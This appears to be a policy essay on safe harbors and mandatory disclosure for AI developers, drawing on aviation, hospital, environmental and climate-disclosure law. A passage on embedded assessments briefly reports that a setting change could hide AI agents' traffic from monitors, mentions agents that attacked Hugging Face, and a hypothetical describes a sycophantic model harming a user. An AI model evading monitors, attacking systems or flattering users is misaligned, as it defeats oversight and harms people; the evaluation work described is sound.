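In 2001 a Danish law made safety reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and others in aviation, and made failing to report an offence. It also promised them confidentiality and shielded them from punishment for most of what they reported within 72 hours. According to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic control company, controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Because the law introduced the protections and the penalty together, it's impossible to say which mattered more. The increase also doesn't show whether flights became safer.

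These schemes protect individuals but give an airline no protection in a damages suit. A similar scheme for AI could protect an engineer who reports a broken safeguard without reducing the developer's liability to anyone it harmed.

### Privileges for hospitals and polluters

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the Act, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, which looks for patterns in analyses from many hospitals. The analysis is then privileged in state and federal courts, with narrow exceptions. Medical records and other original documents remain available to patients, even if the hospital sends copies to the organisation.

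The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80% said its feedback had helped to prevent later harm, though that is the hospitals' own opinion. But the inspector general's reviews of patient records found that 27% of Medicare patients in hospital suffered some harm from their care in October 2008, around the time the first of these organisations started work, and 25% did ten years later. Much else changed in medicine over that decade, but if the Act had transformed safety, the rate should have fallen further.

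Hospitals have also tried to apply the privilege to records it does not cover. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Florida ruled that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. If AI companies had a similar privilege, they would have the same reason to send as many records as possible through the protected channel.

Environmental audits provide better evidence on whether secrecy leads companies to look for problems. In 1993, Oregon passed the first state law making such audits privileged, and about half the states later adopted a privilege, an immunity or both. A 1998 survey of manufacturers by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no relationship between these laws and how much companies audited or disclosed. Many companies were already auditing because they wanted to find violations before an inspector did.

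More audits might not have helped much either. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford (2011) studied factories in Michigan that handled hazardous waste, and found that auditing had no significant long-term effect on whether they obeyed the rules. Factories with poor records were also less likely to audit.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privileges and offered lower fines instead. From 1995, it waived the punitive part of a fine if a company found a violation through its own audit, promptly disclosed it and fixed it. The EPA could still recover whatever the company had saved by breaking the law. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that factories were more likely to use this policy if regulators had recently inspected or penalised them. Leniency seems to work best on companies that expect to be caught. This is a problem for AI because few regulators can inspect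 AI companies.

### Disclosure with compensation

From the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals investigated possible errors, told patients what they found, and offered compensation when the care had been unreasonable. They defended care they thought was sound. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007. After the change, new claims fell by 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell by 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical claim took about five months less to resolve, and the hospitals spent less on compensation and lawyers.

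The Michigan study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across the state in the later years. In 2018, Kachalia and other researchers published a study of similar programmes in Massachusetts that included comparison hospitals. Claims and costs improved at some hospitals but not at others, and the programmes did not make liability worse. This result is weaker than Michigan's, but still useful to hospitals worried that being honest about errors will increase their liability.

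Apology laws require much less of hospitals. By 2019, 39 states had barred patients from using at least some kinds of apology as evidence, in the hope that doctors who could safely apologize would be sued less. "'Sorry' Is Never Enough" (Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi, 2019) tested this using eight years of insurance data on 90% of US doctors in one specialty. The laws made no substantial difference for surgeons, but doctors who did not regularly operate were more likely to be sued after their state passed one, and the average payment rose.

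The most likely explanation is that patients learn from an apology about an error they would otherwise have missed. They can't use the apology as evidence, but they can hire an expert and sue. This benefits patients, since more of them discovered they had a claim. But AI developers could likewise be sued over problems they disclose, even if a rule of evidence keeps the disclosure itself out of court. Michigan's hospitals told patients even more than an apology would, but they also paid them.

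An AI developer would find it difficult to copy the University of Michigan Health System's program of disclosing medical errors and offering compensation. A hospital knows who its patients are and can see when one gets worse, but a chatbot company may have a record of every message without knowing that the user had a stroke the next day. The company could still investigate promptly when a family writes to it, and offer compensation before the family finds a lawyer.

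### Safe harbors proposed for AI

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and related fields. The participants asked what would protect a developer, outside evaluator or government body that describes a danger before anyone has fixed it. They thought that without some protection, people might suppress information that would help everyone prepare. The paper recommends safe harbors for good-faith reports.

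They also recommend disclosing different amounts to different readers. The public would get the main conclusions of a risk model, while trusted technical bodies would see detailed attack scenarios and the numbers behind them. Lawsuits aside, this makes sense because a detailed scenario could help an attacker. But a developer could easily use that reason to withhold something merely embarrassing, so someone else should decide what is dangerous to publish.

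The workshop doesn't say which lawsuits a safe harbor should block, or what would happen to people who were hurt. It cites the aviation system as a response to companies' reluctance to share data with regulators. But that system only gives individuals immunity from the regulator, so it is a good precedent for protecting an AI company's staff but a poor one for protecting the company from lawsuits by its users.

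When NTIA asked for comments on AI accountability, few people discussed safe harbors. Some of those who did doubted that companies should have a safe harbor for harm caused by their systems. Others wanted protection for researchers who test the systems in good faith. NTIA thought a safe harbor might help companies share safety information with each other, and said that people affected by AI should have a say in its design.

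*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents that work for it. The evaluator found that changing one setting could disguise an agent's traffic so that the monitors would probably miss it. METR also found a fault that had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

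An evaluator with that much access may find things the company would rather not have on record. Charnock and colleagues note that courts may order the release of incident reports and board minutes once a company has shared them. If assessments are voluntary, companies that agree to one take on legal risks that others avoid. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle court orders and what the company may redact. They think developers will largely have to accept the remaining risk, because an assessment that couldn't uncover problems wouldn't reassure anyone.

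The safe harbor for evaluators is a contract term in which the developer promises not to sue them if they stay within the agreed limits. It doesn't take away an injured user's right to sue the developer, and the evaluator may be able to testify for the user.

Charnock and colleagues consider four levels of publication: nothing, a statement that an assessment took place, a summary, and a detailed report. A bare statement could mislead readers, who may assume that the company passed. An exit clause, which lets the developer stop publication, might persuade more companies to take part, but developers would tend to block the most unfavorable reports. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive details but not bad news, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

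Outside investigators of AI incidents have not had the independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which does not need an airline's permission to publish what it finds. In summer 2026, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Their agreement let OpenAI redact any nonpublic information except a description of the work's scope and terms.

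### Making companies write things down

Casper and colleagues want to penalise companies for staying silent rather than protect those that report candidly. They quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw may surface "when a lawsuit arises". They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California case about a car whose fuel tank caught fire, in which Ford's own crash tests helped the plaintiff win $3.5 million in punitive damages. They argue that as long as documentation is optional, companies will learn from such cases to write less.

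Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation, most of which concern documents. Developers would have to assess their systems' risks, pay for an independent assessment, explain how they reduce the risks, and monitor what happens after release. Regulators would get the full documents, while the public would get redacted versions. Courts could then compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the European Union, and found that none had explicitly given courts that power.

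If every developer had to assess the same risk, a two-page assessment would look careless beside a rival's forty pages. The plan's comparison would address the advantage that untested companies have over tested ones, provided that the judge compares the quality of the work and not just the number of problems found.

Casper and colleagues expect the objection that such documents will lead to more lawsuits and stricter laws. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information about the products it uses. This is a convincing answer to the companies, but it gives less reason to expect useful documents, because a law can require an assessment but can't make it frank. An engineer who expects to see the assessment in court can fill it with boilerplate and make the real argument only in conversation. Comparing assessments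 from different companies would expose this only if some companies were more candid.

### What California's good-faith exception covers

California's SB 53 already contains a small safe harbor. The law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their safety frameworks. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

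The exception covers a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable. Suppose a developer writes that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and six months later an outside group shows that it can. If the developer ran serious tests and reported them accurately, the exception should protect it. If its managers sincerely believed the claim but nobody had tested it, they acted in good faith but probably not reasonably. If the managers had seen a test that contradicted the claim, they met neither condition.

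The exception excuses honest mistakes in what a company says, but not a missing report. It also doesn't stop a plaintiff from quoting an accurate report. The man with the stroke could use a developer's statement against the developer whether or not the statement complied with SB 53.

The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including failing to report an incident or to follow its own framework. A large developer is one whose annual revenue, including affiliates, is over $500 million, so each fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. A developer that expected a frank report to cost it $20 million in court would save money by staying silent and paying the fine, unless silence also damaged its reputation or led to several violations.

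Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, though employees can bring their own cases if they suffer retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger. Members of the public can't collect a fine over a late or false report, but they may be able to sue over the violation under the Unfair Competition Law, which the nonprofits invoked in November, because it covers conduct that breaks another statute. Developers will argue that SB 53 leaves its enforcement to the attorney general. Ordinary injury claims don't depend on SB 53.

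### Can a state force a company to describe its risks?

A law that requires a company to publish information regulates its speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three tests that courts use. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely manages. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. The most lenient test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, allows a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the burden is reasonable.

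The lenient test has become harder to use. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices at crisis pregnancy centres because abortion was too controversial. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. But the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. A company could correctly argue that scientists also disagree about catastrophic AI risk.

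Two Ninth Circuit decisions about the internet pose a particular problem for AI laws. One blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation. The other blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks they pose to children. *AI Model Facts*, an article Perault wrote for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, concludes that a law can't make developers speculate about future safety risks either. Perault points out that the court applied the First Amendment even to assessments that only the government would see, which would matter for the confidential summaries under SB 53.

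Perault would instead require a short fact sheet with items such as the model's release date, the languages it supports, its scores on standard benchmarks and the location of the company's headquarters. Startups could produce this cheaply, and their costs are a fair concern for an investor in startups. But most of the items have nothing to do with safety. A parent could learn from the sheet when ChatGPT's training data ended, but not that its safeguards weakened in long conversations.

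On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit gave its fullest answer so far, in a case about climate change. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had challenged two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2023. One requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires them to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

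The court left in place the emissions law's requirement that companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these are facts about the company that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the judges' comparison of such figures to "product warnings in capital markets". The requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers probably fails, because a company doesn't control those emissions and often has to estimate them.

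The climate-risk law is probably unconstitutional as a whole. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law requires companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans. The court saw these as value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject and suggested that California could encourage voluntary disclosure instead.

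Courts applying the same division would uphold much of SB 53. Incident reports describe what happened and test results describe what the developer measured, and both concern the company's own product, which customers are deciding whether to buy. The requirement to publish a safety framework is probably defensible too, because the judges in the social media case suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. SB 53 goes further, though, by also requiring large developers to adopt a framework. The assessments of catastrophic risk look most vulnerable, since they are predictions about a contested subject. California's best answer is that the law doesn't make developers endorse the state's view, and that a developer may write that the risk is negligible if it honestly thinks so. However, letting companies make their own assessments did not save the climate-risk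 law.

The ruling also contains some evidence for compulsory disclosure. According to WilmerHale, the court credited studies in which companies' emissions fell by about 7% to 8% when the companies had to report them. Emissions are much easier to measure than a chatbot's safety, but the finding suggests that requiring companies to publish plain facts can change what they do.

None of this is final. The court decided only who was likely to win, and one of the three judges partly dissented. A lower court must also decide whether the emissions law can survive without the part about suppliers and customers. xAI's appeal over AB 2013 is before the same court. On 18 November the company asked the judges to reverse the refusal to suspend that law, and they had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

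### An example of a narrow rule

A legislature could borrow from several of these systems at once. The following rule would apply when a developer learns that its model may have contributed to a death or serious injury:

1. Within 30 days, the developer must report the facts to a regulator and to the injured person or the family, if it can identify them. The facts include what the model did, what earlier tests had shown, and what the developer has changed.
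2. The developer may add an analysis of why the failure happened and what it should have done differently. The injured person can read the analysis but can't use it as evidence in a suit for damages.
3. Facts get no protection, even if the analysis mentions them. Neither do documents from before the injury.
4. The developer loses the protection if it reports late without a good reason, knowingly hides or misstates an important fact, or uses the analysis in its own defence.

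The first clause requires disclosure only of facts, which fits the Ninth Circuit's distinction. The second encourages opinions without requiring them. It also follows the rule for air crashes rather than the one for hospitals, so the injured person can learn from the analysis even though the jury never sees it. It would be better for Congress than a state to pass such a rule, because federal courts might not follow a state's law on what a jury can hear.

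Suppose the man with the stroke writes to the developer on 1 March, and on 20 March the developer sends him a frank report with the chat log and the 2% test result. In the report's analysis, the safety team writes that training had rewarded the model for agreeing with users, and that the company should have delayed the release. The man can use the log, the test result and any messages from before his stroke in court. Because of the analysis, he also knows to ask for the training records and to question the people who approved the release. He can't show a jury the sentence about the delay, which would have impressed them. This weakens his case, but without the protection the safety team might never have written that sentence.

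Suppose the developer reports on time but writes that no test had shown the problem, and the man's lawyer finds the 2% result in discovery. If the developer knew about the result, the analysis loses its protection, and the jury can read it alongside the evidence of the lie. If the team had honestly missed an old test, the analysis stays protected, though the test itself is still evidence. The judge would have to decide whether the developer knew, and companies would fight hard over that decision. A harder case is an executive who testifies that nobody thought the release should have waited. A judge should be able to admit the one sentence in the analysis that contradicts this, as courts already admit evidence of later repairs to contradict testimony, because otherwise the rule would protect false testimony.

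If the developer sends no report, it has broken the law, and anything it wrote internally about the stroke gets no special protection. The rule works here only if the penalty for not reporting is large enough. In the earlier example, publishing a bad result cost a developer 10 and hiding it carried an expected penalty of 6, so developers withheld the worst 8% of results. If protecting the analysis cut the cost of publishing to 8, and a larger fine raised the expected penalty to 8, they would withhold nothing. These numbers are illustrative, but a fine of $1 million would probably be too small.

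A developer can also avoid the rule by not finding out about harm. It might not read complaints, or might not ask what happened to users whose conversations its systems had flagged. The rule would therefore need to treat a developer as knowing what a reasonable one would have learned, and someone outside the company would need to be able to check. For chatbots, a dead user's family could do this by reading the conversations on the user's phone, as the Raines did. For an AI agent working inside the company, there may be no outsider who can check unless an evaluator is already working there.
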